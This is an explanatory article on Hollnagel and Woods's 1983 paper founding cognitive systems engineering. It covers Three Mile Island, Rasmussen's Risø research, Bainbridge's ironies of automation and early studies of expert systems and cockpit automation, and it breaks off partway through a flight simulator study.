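# "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles" (Hollnagel and Woods, 1983)

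## Control rooms and the problem of the operator, 1979 to 1982

"Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles", by Erik Hollnagel and David D. Woods, appeared in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* in 1983. It argues that engineers should analyse people and the machines they run as a single "cognitive system" that plans and acts on what it knows. The paper named the field of cognitive systems engineering (CSE), which analyses, designs and evaluates human-machine systems as cognitive systems. The journal, by then renamed the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, reprinted the paper in 1999. Hollnagel and Woods both worked on nuclear power, and they wrote in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when engineers and psychologists were trying to work out why trained operators had misread their plant.

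Such questions belonged to human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how to fit equipment and work to people's bodies, senses and minds. It took shape during the Second World War. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes cockpits, gun sights and radios whose designers had often ignored the people who would use them. Operators could not read the displays, or fit into the seat, or reach the controls. Psychologists, physiologists and doctors measured bodies and eyesight, ran experiments and collected the results in handbooks for design engineers. Some people called this "knobs and dials engineering". It corrected many of the wartime errors, and decades later specialists were still doing the same kind of work, along with studies of how heavy a workload people could bear.

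From about 1955 a more mathematical approach developed alongside it. Engineers described a pilot or a helmsman with the same equations they used for an automatic controller, and for steering and similar tasks the best models predicted human responses with 95% accuracy. In 1965 Duane McRuer and colleagues observed that human operators adapt to whatever they control, so the behaviour of person and machine together stays roughly constant even though the person's own behaviour changes. This observation anticipates Hollnagel and Woods, since it implies that person and machine should be modelled together. But the equations needed a well-defined task, and Sheridan judged them "relatively helpless" with work such as medical diagnosis.

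Designers also had to divide tasks between people and machines, which is called function allocation. The traditional method was to list what each does better. The best-known list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, credited people with judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed, force and routine repetition. The practice in process plants was cruder. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, describe it as automating the well-structured functions and asking the operator to cope with the rest, using some information about the plant and some education in how the process works. They called this "clearly inadequate", even when designers made heroic efforts to write instructions for the abnormal situations they had analysed; such instructions do not help in situations that nobody foresaw.

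Under this rule, each advance in automation took routine work away from operators and left them the exceptions. Their job became supervisory control, which meant watching automatic systems and stepping in when something went wrong. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, explain that engineers could not remove the operator entirely because a power plant has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, and nobody can predict every way they may malfunction. The operator must therefore take over from the automatic controls in rare and serious disturbances, with little preparation. Hollnagel and Lind repeat a 1975 description of the job as 99 percent boredom and 1 percent terror.

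Hollnagel and Woods argue that the control room made this harder because it gave information about individual parts. An operator might face thousands of separate alarms and have to infer from them what the plant as a whole was doing. They compare this to repairing a watch. Someone who knows only how the pieces move, and not what the escapement is for or that the watch keeps time, will have great trouble diagnosing several faults at once.

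### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with what Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". John Kemeny chaired the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, whose twelve members the US president appointed two weeks later. The commission found that a relief valve had opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but had failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, according to the incident summary *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023).

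The control room's indicator light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it, not whether it had closed. On the day of the accident, the operators did not realise that the valve was still open, and the light added to the confusion. The President's Commission records that the light was installed after the valve had stuck open a year earlier.

Other evidence suggested that the light was wrong. The trade outlet BTW Media lists unusually hot drain piping, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But an operator who believed that the valve was shut had to explain each of these some other way. The cooling water also reached saturation, the point at which water boils at a given pressure. The commission found that the operators were generally familiar with saturation but had never been specifically trained in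 its dangers inside the core, and they did not see what it meant.

Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but missed two lights showing that closed valves blocked both water lines. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Human factors specialists had known since the 1940s what to do about displays that people cannot see. The relief valve's light posed a different problem. It indicated the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to indicate the valve's state, so making the light easier to see would not have helped.

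The President's Commission concluded that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It attributed that action to poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn from previous incidents, and defects in the design of the control room, for which it held the utility, the equipment suppliers and the federal regulator responsible. Given these problems, it was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The commission can be quoted in support of blaming the operators, but its fuller explanation concerns the system in which they worked.

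After the accident, as Sheridan puts it, the nuclear industry suddenly "discovered" human factors. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) recall that the accident also drew engineers, psychologists, social scientists and regulators into a long debate about what "human error" meant. They date the start of that debate partly to a 1980 conference in Columbia Falls, Maine.

### Rasmussen's group at Risø

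A Danish group had been working towards the same problem for much longer. Risø National Laboratory was a centre for research on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Andersen, in *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*, describes the engineer Jens Rasmussen as the "powerful head" of its Electronics Department. Rasmussen began in the early 1960s with the reliability of reactor instruments, and Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, traces how the question then widened to include the operator. Designers cannot think of every combination of rare faults, and spare equipment for all of them would cost too much. A person can improvise, but the same inventiveness makes human mistakes hard to predict, and a 1976 Risø report called the human element "the imp of the system".

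The group's evidence came largely from people doing real or realistic work. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) describes a trial of a prototype digital console in a research reactor and two field studies of professional operators. Rasmussen also analysed records of operators thinking aloud, but these were of limited use because a skilled operator often goes straight from a familiar pattern to an action and has no reasoning to report. Rasmussen and Lind argue that the psychological mechanisms can be observed only when this smooth adaptation breaks down, which is why Rasmussen turned to reports of errors.

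This led to a distinction between three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practised and needs little conscious control. In rule-based performance, the operator recognises a situation and applies a known rule. In what Rasmussen called knowledge-based performance, no rule fits, so the operator has to make a new plan by reasoning from a mental model, a working idea of how the plant functions. The levels work together. Rasmussen and Lind remark that one decision to go home for dinner may be enough to get a driver there, as long as nothing disturbs the ride.

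The job of an automated plant's supervisor is to handle disturbances. Rasmussen and Lind therefore saw support for knowledge-based work as a major problem of interface design, and linked it to what the psychologist Donald Norman was calling "cognitive engineering". They hoped computers would help, and a 1981 Risø report, "Coping with complexity", discussed how computers could assist plant operators during disturbances. A later retrospective, also called *Coping with complexity*, observes that people then saw computers as the solution but now see them as the source of the problem. Rasmussen saw some of the danger. In a 1986 passage quoted in Flach's *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), he warned that the designer of a computer aid has to predict which decision strategy the operator will choose. If the prediction is wrong, the operator may be worse off than with the old equipment.

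Predicting strategies requires data, and the available data were messy. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, sorted the records into four kinds. Routine event reports contained checklists and short comments, and covered only things that had gone wrong. Interviews after an incident went deeper but had the same bias towards failure. Training simulators also covered normal operation, and supplied computer logs and the instructor's evaluation. Research simulators offered the most information, because the experimenters knew in advance which fault would occur, could record operators thinking aloud, and could replay the session afterwards and ask them to comment.

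The report lays out one path from any of these records to a general description of what operators can do:

1. The analyst starts with raw fragments, such as a log entry or a remark.
2. Arranging the fragments along a time line gives an account of what happened, still in the operators' own professional language.
3. The analyst translates that account into the formal terms of information processing and decision theory, and so begins to explain the performance as well as describe it.
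4. Comparing many such cases gives a "prototypical" performance, the usual course of activity in events of that type. Errors can then be described as typical deviations from it.
5. Removing the context leaves a "competence description": the mental models, strategies and preferences that operators can bring to a whole class of situations.

Each stage had its use. An instructor could go over the early accounts with a trainee. The prototypical performance was unsuitable for that, but a training centre could use it to judge its programme without judging individuals. Designers needed the competence description to predict how people might perform in a control room that did not yet exist.

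Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, uses a later study of anaesthetists to show how specific observations can be restated as general claims. The field notes record that anaesthetists fill syringes in advance and lay them out in a fixed order. In more general terms, they are giving themselves reminders and moving work out of the busy period. A still more general description, which leaves out medicine, is that experienced practitioners simplify their later responses by anticipating what may happen and reorganising the workspace. That description could apply equally to a reactor crew, and observing one would be a way to check.

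How far to trust such a statement depends a good deal on who produced it. Hollnagel and colleagues admitted that the upper steps required considerable experience and knowledge of theory, so two analysts with different theories might well extract different competences from the same logs. They did offer a check at the prototypical stage, where an analyst can ask whether a new case fits the pattern. Hollnagel told Sanderson in 2016 that the framework was meant as a practical tool for engineers rather than a formal model for academics. It was still a way of describing the operator, and the analyst treated the plant and its computers as context to be removed at the end.

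### The authors and the date of the paper

Hollnagel was a psychologist and former computer programmer. He taught at the University of Aarhus and was a research fellow at Risø from 1978 to 1982. In *1981-1990*, he writes that the aftermath of Three Mile Island shaped the agenda at Risø. In 1982 he moved to the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway to help set up a laboratory for man-machine research. Woods was in the United States at Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, and had been studying how people work with complex machines since about 1979.

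Hollnagel and Woods shared an interest in nuclear operators. Sanderson writes that Woods quickly absorbed the Risø framework, and that one of the pair's first joint papers, in 1982, described it briefly for American readers. Both also distrusted "human error" as the usual verdict on accidents, and Woods and colleagues later thanked Hollnagel for always reminding them that the term is just a label.

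Woods recalled in 2023 that he and Hollnagel wrote the founding paper in the second half of 1981, that it came out as a report in February 1982, and that the journal version is identical. A later author cites Hollnagel (2012) as saying that CSE was first proposed in 1980. These dates need not conflict, since Woods was dating the manuscript and its publication, not the proposal.

The numbering of the Risø reports supports Woods. The paper was number 2330 in the laboratory's M series. It falls between number 2313, which Hollnagel dates to October 1981 in *1981*, a list of that year's reports, and Rasmussen and Lind's number 2349, dated April 1982. Hollnagel and Lind cite the paper as 1982 in their text and 1981 in their reference list, an easy mistake because Hollnagel and Woods finished the report in 1981 and the laboratory issued it in 1982. The journal published it in 1983, in volume 18,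 pages 583 to 600.

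## What the paper argued

### From physical to cognitive description

In *Cognitive systems engineering*, the reprint of their paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) start from the level at which other researchers described man-machine systems, their term for operators together with the technology they control. Traditional approaches, they write in the abstract, work mainly on "the physical and physiological level", as the wartime studies of reach and eyesight did. Cognitive systems engineering (CSE) describes cognitive functions, such as working out what state the plant is in or planning how to bring it back to normal.

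Hollnagel and Woods still saw a place for ergonomics. They write that the machine should suit its user on a cognitive level "rather than just on the level of physical functions", which implies that physical fit matters too. Hollnagel and Lind take a similar view of interfaces in their 1982 paper on self-reference, which includes a short summary of CSE. They accept that the layout of instruments and the size and colour of knobs matter, but argue that the interface must also help the operator identify what has gone wrong. They hoped that a computer could show the operator the plant's functions and purposes as well as its parts. Elsewhere in the 1982 paper, they write more harshly that neither control theory nor human factors can offer "any viable solutions" to problems of this complexity. But they go on to propose combining those disciplines with cybernetics, systems theory and artificial intelligence,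 so they presumably meant that the older methods would fail on their own.

### The case against taking the system apart

Hollnagel and Woods also reject the idea that a man-machine system is "decomposable by mechanistic principles". An engineer who decomposes a system this way describes how each part's outputs follow from its inputs, then predicts the whole by connecting the parts. This works for a pump, whose characteristics stay the same whatever pipe it is connected to, but less well for people. McRuer had already found that operators change their behaviour to fit whatever they control, so a description of a person at one machine may not hold at another.

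Hollnagel and Lind make the more philosophical argument that a mechanistic description of the operator is a "blatant contradiction" of the reason for having one. If the operator were only a complicated automaton with certain limits of perception and movement, engineers could build another automaton to do the same job, and the plant would not need an operator. But plants need operators because engineers cannot automate everything.

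This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Hollnagel and Woods wanted. Engineers could not automate the whole job because they could not predict every fault, which Hollnagel and Lind themselves attributed to the limits of the language available for describing the plant. This is a limit on what designers know, so an operator could be purely a mechanism and still cope with unlisted faults by learning, as could a machine that learned. The argument does show, more practically, that a designer who keeps an operator for unforeseen events cannot also specify in advance what the operator will do in them.

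Woods gave better evidence in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He describes analyses, some done with Robert Sorkin, of two decision makers in series: an automatic monitor that raises an alarm and a person who checks whether the alarm is right. The pair's performance depended on the monitor's threshold for raising an alarm and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. Even a sensitive monitor's alarms quickly lost their value as evidence if its threshold was biased for or against reporting an event.

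Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a fault is present in 100 of 10,000 checks. At a low threshold, the monitor catches 99 of the faults but also raises false alarms in 10% of the other 9,900 checks, so only 99 of its 1,089 alarms (about 9%) are real. At a higher threshold, it catches 90 faults and raises false alarms in 1% of the other checks, so 90 of its 189 alarms (about 48%) are real. In the standard theory of signal detection, the monitor is equally sensitive at both settings. But a busy operator may begin to ignore the monitor if ten out of eleven of its alarms are false, and then catching nine more faults doesn't help. An engineer who counts only the faults caught would overlook this and think the low threshold safer.

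The analyses show that testing each part alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about the pair. The parts can still be modeled separately, as Woods and the others did before working out how they interacted.

### The definition of a cognitive system

In place of a decomposable machine, Hollnagel and Woods put the cognitive system, which they define in a passage that Flach quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*. The definition has several parts:

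- The system's behaviour is goal oriented, so it acts to bring about some result. Hollnagel and Lind add that unless an observer can identify the goal, there is no way to tell a controller from the thing it controls.
- It works by "symbol manipulation", that is, by operating on things that stand for other things, as a number on a gauge stands for a pressure.
- It uses heuristic knowledge: rules of thumb about the world that usually work but carry no guarantee.
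- It is adaptive and can "view a problem in more than one way". An operator may consider a pump as a piece of machinery or as part of what keeps the reactor cool.
- It is "not only data driven, but also concept driven". An operator who looks at a gauge because an alarm has sounded is responding to data. One who suspects a leak and goes looking for a hot drainpipe before any alarm sounds is following a concept.
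- It uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan its actions and change them.

"Symbol manipulation" is the odd item on this list because it seems to bring in a theory of the mind. In 1976 the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that manipulating symbols makes intelligent action possible, whether in a brain or a computer. Anyone who accepted this would have good reason to think that machines could be cognitive systems. But the phrase is hard to reconcile with a paper Hollnagel wrote with Lind at about the same time, which rejects the "mechanistic philosophies" they thought were dominating psychology and cites Simon as an example. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers Rasmussen's skill-based performance, in which a practised operator acts with little conscious control. A defender could reply that symbol manipulation need not be conscious, though that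 makes it harder to test whether a system is doing it.

The rest of the argument does not depend on the phrase "symbol manipulation". A designer has to find out what the operator knows and expects, and can do so without deciding whether thinking is a kind of computing. When Woods restated the definition of a cognitive system in 1985, he dropped symbol manipulation but kept goals, self-knowledge and the pairing of data with concepts. In 2005, Hollnagel and Woods redefined a cognitive system by its ability to control what it does.

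### Why a controller needs knowledge of itself

Self-knowledge is the most demanding condition in the definition, and Hollnagel and Lind's paper is the best guide to it. They describe control as a relation between three systems: the process (A), everything in the surroundings that disturbs it (B), and the controller (C). C reads A's outputs, *y*, and adjusts A's inputs, *x*, so that the whole meets some goal despite the disturbances, *z*. In a heated room, *y* is the temperature, *x* is the heater setting and *z* might be cold air from an open window.

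To choose *x* well, the controller has to predict what the process will do, so it needs some model of its environment. Hollnagel and Lind cite a 1976 proof of this by Francis and Wonham, and add that it would be obvious without one. They argue that the controller also needs a model of itself if its environment contains another cognitive system. When people talk, they assume that the listener is the same kind of being, and they have to recognise when someone is referring to them. Similarly, an operator's next action depends partly on what the operator thinks the controller is doing, so the controller needs some representation of itself to anticipate the operator.

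This reasoning applies only to controllers that have to cooperate with someone. Many others manage without a model of themselves, as Hollnagel and Lind's own example of a thermostat shows. They call a thermostat adaptive because it responds to feedback, but it applies fixed rules that it cannot change. Their higher standard, outer-oriented self-reflectivity, requires a system to learn about itself from how other systems react to it and to adjust its pattern of activity accordingly. A crew meets this standard if it sees that its last three corrections have made the pressure swing more widely and decides to wait longer between adjustments.

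Hollnagel and Lind also named an inner-oriented kind of self-reflectivity, in which a system thinks about how it adapts, but they set it aside. They believed that few machines of their day treated the user as a cognitive system, and they doubted that artificial intelligence would provide a ready-made solution. People would have to build self-reflectivity into the machines, and to do that they would first have to understand their own self-reflectivity.

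### Whether the whole system is cognitive

Hollnagel and Woods write that, under their definition, people are "obviously" cognitive systems, machines are "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems, and a man-machine system "regarded as a whole" is "definitely" one. Flach also quotes these statements in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*.

The last statement does not follow from the definition alone, because a whole need not have the properties of its parts. A person in a lift can do arithmetic, but it would be strange to conclude that the person and the lift together can. One could defend the statement by saying that the whole plans and changes its actions because the people in it do. Lintern (2009), in *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems*, similarly writes that such systems are cognitive through the "cognitive work of the humans in the system". This makes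 "definitely" reasonable, but it also makes the claim rather weak, since a carpenter with a hammer would then count as a cognitive system.

A more interesting claim would be that the whole can know or plan something that none of its members can. Suppose that one operator has seen the pressure fall, another has noticed a hot pipe, and, according to a manual on the shelf, the two signs together mean a leak. Whether the crew and control room can use this knowledge depends on whether the operators talk to each other and someone opens the manual, and somebody would have to observe them to find out. "Definitely" is too strong for this version, because the answer will vary between control rooms and perhaps from one night to the next.

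The statement seems best read as a choice of description, as "regarded as a whole" also suggests. Hollnagel took a similar view in a paper on decision making written at Halden, describing the modelling of decisions as a "hermeneutical exercise", one that depends on interpretation and cannot rest purely on data or formal theory. Hollnagel argues that an adequate model has to capture the complexity of both the person and the machine. It must also treat decision-making systems as both causal and intentional, which means the analyst needs to explain what makes events happen and what the system is trying to achieve.

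Woods proposed a way to judge whether a choice of description is a good one. The designer should treat the person and the machine as the system, and call it effective if the two can do better together than either could alone. Woods also narrowed the claim in the 1985 article, which describes a "third type of cognitive system" made up of human and artificial cognitive systems. A crew with ordinary dials counts as a cognitive system under the 1983 wording, but would not be one of this third type unless the dials were themselves cognitive. In a later summary of the field, Hollnagel wrote that the performance of the whole system matters more than the interaction between its parts.

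### The operator's model and the machine's image

Hollnagel and Woods treat it as generally accepted that operators use a model of the machine, which consists of their beliefs about how it works and what state it is in. They add that the machine has an image of the operator, meaning the assumptions about the user built into its design.

Even simple objects have such an image of the user. Hollnagel and Lind give the example of a guitar, whose maker makes the physical assumptions that the player is right-handed, has five fingers on each hand and has a certain strength. A traffic light also depends on functional assumptions, since its designers expect drivers to tell the colours apart and follow a rule for each. Hollnagel and Lind place human factors at this functional level, a somewhat more generous description of the field than "physical and physiological". For very complex processes, they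 want the machine's image of the user to be cognitive as well, so that the design treats the user as someone who reasons, plans and has expectations.

The valve light at Three Mile Island illustrates the difference, although Hollnagel and Woods do not mention it in their abstract. The design's physical and functional assumptions about the user were sound, because an operator could see the light and tell whether it was on. Its cognitive assumption was wrong, because it relied on the operator remembering, during a confusing emergency, that the light showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position.

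The parallel the abstract draws between the operator's model of the machine and the machine's image of the operator is loose. An operator can revise a mistaken model after a surprise, but the image in an ordinary control panel stays as the designer left it until somebody changes the panel. Hollnagel and Lind saw nothing in principle to stop a machine from developing its own image of the operator, but in most cases the designer supplied it.

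### What would count as a match

Hollnagel and Woods argued that designers must "strive to obtain a match" between the machine's image and the characteristics of its users. Their abstract includes no measure of this match.

It need not mean that the machine should think like a person. In the 1986 passage that Flach quotes in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, Rasmussen denies this because computers and people have different strengths. He thinks the computer should instead deliver its results at the right steps in the operator's decision, and in a form that suits the operator's strategy.

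A match could also mean that the designer's assumptions about users are accurate. Woods gives an example of how these assumptions can fail. Some consultation programs of the time attached likelihood figures to possible diagnoses. Often the figures could only be used to rank the diagnoses, but the display made the differences between them look meaningful. A doctor who saw 80 beside one disease and 40 beside another might well conclude that the first was twice as likely, which the figures didn't support.

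Accuracy is not enough, though, because users have weaknesses as well as strengths. Woods describes operators who fixate on their first assessment of a situation. A display that fitted this habit would keep showing them evidence for what they already believed, making an accident more likely. Woods argues that a good system should instead encourage people to explore more possibilities, so the designer has to consider the demands of the work as well as users' habits.

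Joint performance is a better standard for this reason, but it is measured late in a project and does not explain a failure. A designer could combine the two standards by writing down what users are expected to conclude from a display, then checking in a simulator whether they do. For the valve light, it would have been enough to stop the simulation and ask the operators what the light meant. If they answered that the valve was shut, the designer would have found the mismatch before it caused any harm in the plant.

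### What changes in design work

Hollnagel and Woods claim that CSE can contribute to every stage of design, "from cognitive task analysis to final evaluation". Cognitive task analysis means finding out what people must notice, know and decide to do a job. An analyst studying movements would record that the operator looks at the panel, reads the valve light and presses a button. In a cognitive analysis, the analyst would ask whether the operator can tell if water is escaping, which other instruments bear on the question, and what the operator should do if the readings conflict. A designer who asked these questions would have a reason to put a sensor on the valve itself.

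The analysis also affects what a designer decides to build. Woods thought that a designer who sees people diagnosing poorly should first find out which part of their performance is the bottleneck, rather than go straight to building a machine that makes the diagnosis. If operators overlook relevant data, a tool that directs their attention to it may help more than one that gives them an answer.

Testing only the machine at the end of a project would miss problems in how people work with it. Woods imagines a computer consultant whose developers judge it by whether its answers are usually correct. The user types in the data, receives a solution, and may accept or reject it. Woods remarks that the developers are in effect using the person as an interface between the machine and its environment. In this design, the operator's job is to gather data and catch the machine's mistakes. Woods says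 very little was known about whether people can catch these mistakes, and they may lose the necessary skill if the machine does most of the work.

### The title

Hollnagel and Woods's title reverses "old wine in new bottles", a common complaint about familiar ideas given a new name. The reversal comes close to the proverb's source in the Gospel of Matthew, where new wine has to go into new bottles because it would burst old ones. On this reading, the wine is the study of cognitive functions, and the bottles are the new unit of analysis, the cognitive system. The title then implies that engineers could not simply add some psychology to their existing methods.

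Some of the paper's ideas predated it. *Design of joint systems*, a later paper on CSE, calls the idea that people and technology form a functional unity "as such not new" in its abstract. McRuer had in effect modelled pilot and aircraft together in the 1960s, and Rasmussen's group had studied the thinking of plant operators for years before Hollnagel and Woods wrote. The paper's framing has a stronger claim to being new, since it gave these ideas one definition and made the whole system the thing to design and evaluate.

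The name "cognitive systems engineering" caused trouble, however. Flach quotes a 2017 blog post in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* in which Hollnagel points out that it can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. Flach thinks the 1983 definition clearly supports the second meaning, but complains that many people still divide the system into components and apply ordinary systems engineering to the cognitive ones.

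## Reception and first tests, 1983 to 1999

### Three programmes with similar names

Like Hollnagel and Woods, Donald Norman wanted to bring the study of thinking into engineering. He wrote a technical report called "Steps Towards a Cognitive Engineering" in San Diego in 1981, and a version of it became a book chapter in 1986. Norman described cognitive engineering as a type of applied cognitive science. In the passages Flach quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, he says its goals are to find principles of human action that designers can use and to devise systems that are "pleasant to use", even fun. He thought cognitive science already had a lot to offer, though he called the gaps in it "appalling". He also expected that improving a device in one respect would usually make it worse in another, so part of the engineer's job was to show the trade-offs.

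Norman was mostly thinking of a person struggling with a device, often a computer. Rasmussen worried more about the safety of supervisory control, and Flach notes that Rasmussen cited the accident at Three Mile Island and the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India. His method, which became known as cognitive work analysis, starts from the work. Sanderson describes it as a set of templates for identifying the constraints people must act within. For example, a reactor's cooling system must carry away heat as fast as the core produces it, regardless of who is on shift or what their screens show.

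Norman began with the user and the device, Rasmussen with the demands of the work, and Hollnagel and Woods with the people and machines together. Readers cannot tell these approaches apart by the titles of the books and papers. Rasmussen subtitled a 1986 book "An Approach to Cognitive Engineering", and in 1994 he and two colleagues titled another *Cognitive Systems Engineering*.

Hollnagel later wrote the two readings of the name "cognitive systems engineering" as C(SE) and (CS)E. Under the first, an engineer building an alarm system would follow the usual steps of systems engineering and add a study of what operators need to notice and decide. Under the second, the engineer would treat the crew and its alarms together as the system being engineered. If the crew had learned to ignore an alarm that met its specification, the alarm could pass under the first reading but would fail under the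 second, because the crew and the alarm together would miss the fault. Flach compares such a system to a sports team, which is more than a collection of players.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, described the same problem in automated plants without using the idea of a cognitive system. She presented her paper in Baden-Baden in September 1982, seven months after Hollnagel and Woods's report came out. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one might expect. Designers may try to eliminate operators because they think them unreliable, but still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to how anyone will do them.

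One of these jobs is taking over by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without practice, so an operator who has long been watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, and they must then work out whether a swinging gauge reflects the fault or their own clumsy correction.

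Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly when the automatic controls fail doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that when very little happens on a source, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. When a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the person has no way to check its decisions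 as it makes them.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. If they had to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they could follow, even if this made it less efficient. She thought introducing artificial failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the system. She also suggested that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, since its operators would get so little practice.

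Bainbridge and CSE agree on a good deal, including that lists of what people and machines each do better are not enough. She got this far by examining the operator's job, which is a reason to doubt that engineers needed a new unit of analysis to see the problem. The new unit helps more in judging a solution. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A designer who assessed only the computer's advice would have missed this. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term "ironies" to human factors engineering itself, for solutions that add to the problem they are meant to reduce.

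### From a definition to a research programme

Woods applied the idea of a joint system to expert systems, programs that use specialists' knowledge to solve problems such as diagnosing a disease. In 1985 Woods imagined a computer consultant whose user remains responsible for the outcome but may have little real authority over it. If the consequences of overriding the machine and being wrong would be too serious, the user may accept whatever it recommends. Other users may reject all its recommendations, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind", and pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both responsibility and authority.

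One of his examples is a complaint about programs for laying out integrated circuits. The program does the whole layout without letting the engineer take part, but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the program put things where it did and has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

Developers of medical programs often treated doctors' reluctance to use them as a separate problem of "user acceptance". Two developers suggested letting doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. Woods thought that reluctance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work between user and machine. Reluctance alone would be weak evidence of this, since a doctor might also dislike a well-designed program, but Woods's view gave developers a reason to examine the division of work as well as the doctors.

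Woods turned to studies of human advisers for an idea of what good advice looks like. James Alty and Michael Coombs had observed staff helping university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced an answer with little explanation. The answer often solved a problem similar to the user's instead of the actual one. In the better sessions, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

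Woods saw a "striking parallel" between the bad advisers and the expert systems. He proposed that a program should criticise the user's own plan, such as by warning of a side effect, or display the situation so that the user could see the consequences of an action. The comparison makes this plausible, but the advisers in the studies were all human. A program that interrupted at the wrong moment with irrelevant criticisms might be worse than one that just gave an answer.

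Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) then studied technicians who used a real expert system to diagnose faults. Their paper, *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, appeared in the same journal as the 1983 paper. Woods cited it, along with several other studies, in the overview that opens Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, to support the claim that practitioners adapt new technology to the task at hand, usually in ways its designers did not anticipate. If so, a developer cannot learn how a diagnostic program will perform in a workshop by checking its answers in the laboratory.

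In 1988 Woods gave the programme a simple framework, the cognitive systems triad, made up of agents (the people and machines that do the cognitive work), artifacts (displays and other tools) and the external world, with its demands and constraints. Sanderson explains that, for Woods, nobody can understand cognitive work by studying the three separately and then combining the results. Studies should therefore involve qualified people, problems that really arise in their work, and tools like those they use. Woods complained that researchers typically denied people even a pencil and paper in laboratory studies of problem solving.

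A study of one cockpit or control room may reveal little about any other. To address this, Woods proposed that researchers build a realistic situation around a general difficulty they want to study, instead of just recording whatever happens. He also argued that "designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration", and that putting a design into use is a way to test the hypothesis.

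### Pilots and the flight management system

By 1993 Woods was at Ohio State University, where he and Nadine Sarter studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an aircraft along a set route. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit, or use a separate panel to change altitude, speed or heading quickly. The system had many modes, each a different way of controlling the aircraft, and offered at least five methods of changing altitude.

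A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The idea came from Norman and others who had studied fairly simple computer programs, which changed modes only when the user told them to. A flight management system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or when a pilot's command would make the aircraft climb dangerously steeply. Pilots therefore have to keep track of changes they did not ask for. If they miss one, the automation may do something they did not expect, which is called an automation surprise.

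Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with a crash in Bangalore, India. The aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one. Without any separate command, this selection put the system into a descent mode that left the engines idling and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

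To see how well pilots understood these systems, Sarter and Woods first collected pilots' reports of problems and watched crews training on the new cockpits. They built the recurring problems into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, on a training simulator for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown that aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind and recorded what the pilot did. The researchers asked further questions during quiet parts of the flight.

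Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with any of five routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, would push the throttles forward again after a pilot pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out this step. The other four included it at once, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose. Three of the sixteen realised their omission when the researchers asked about the autothrottle, which suggests that they knew the step but had not recalled it when they needed it.

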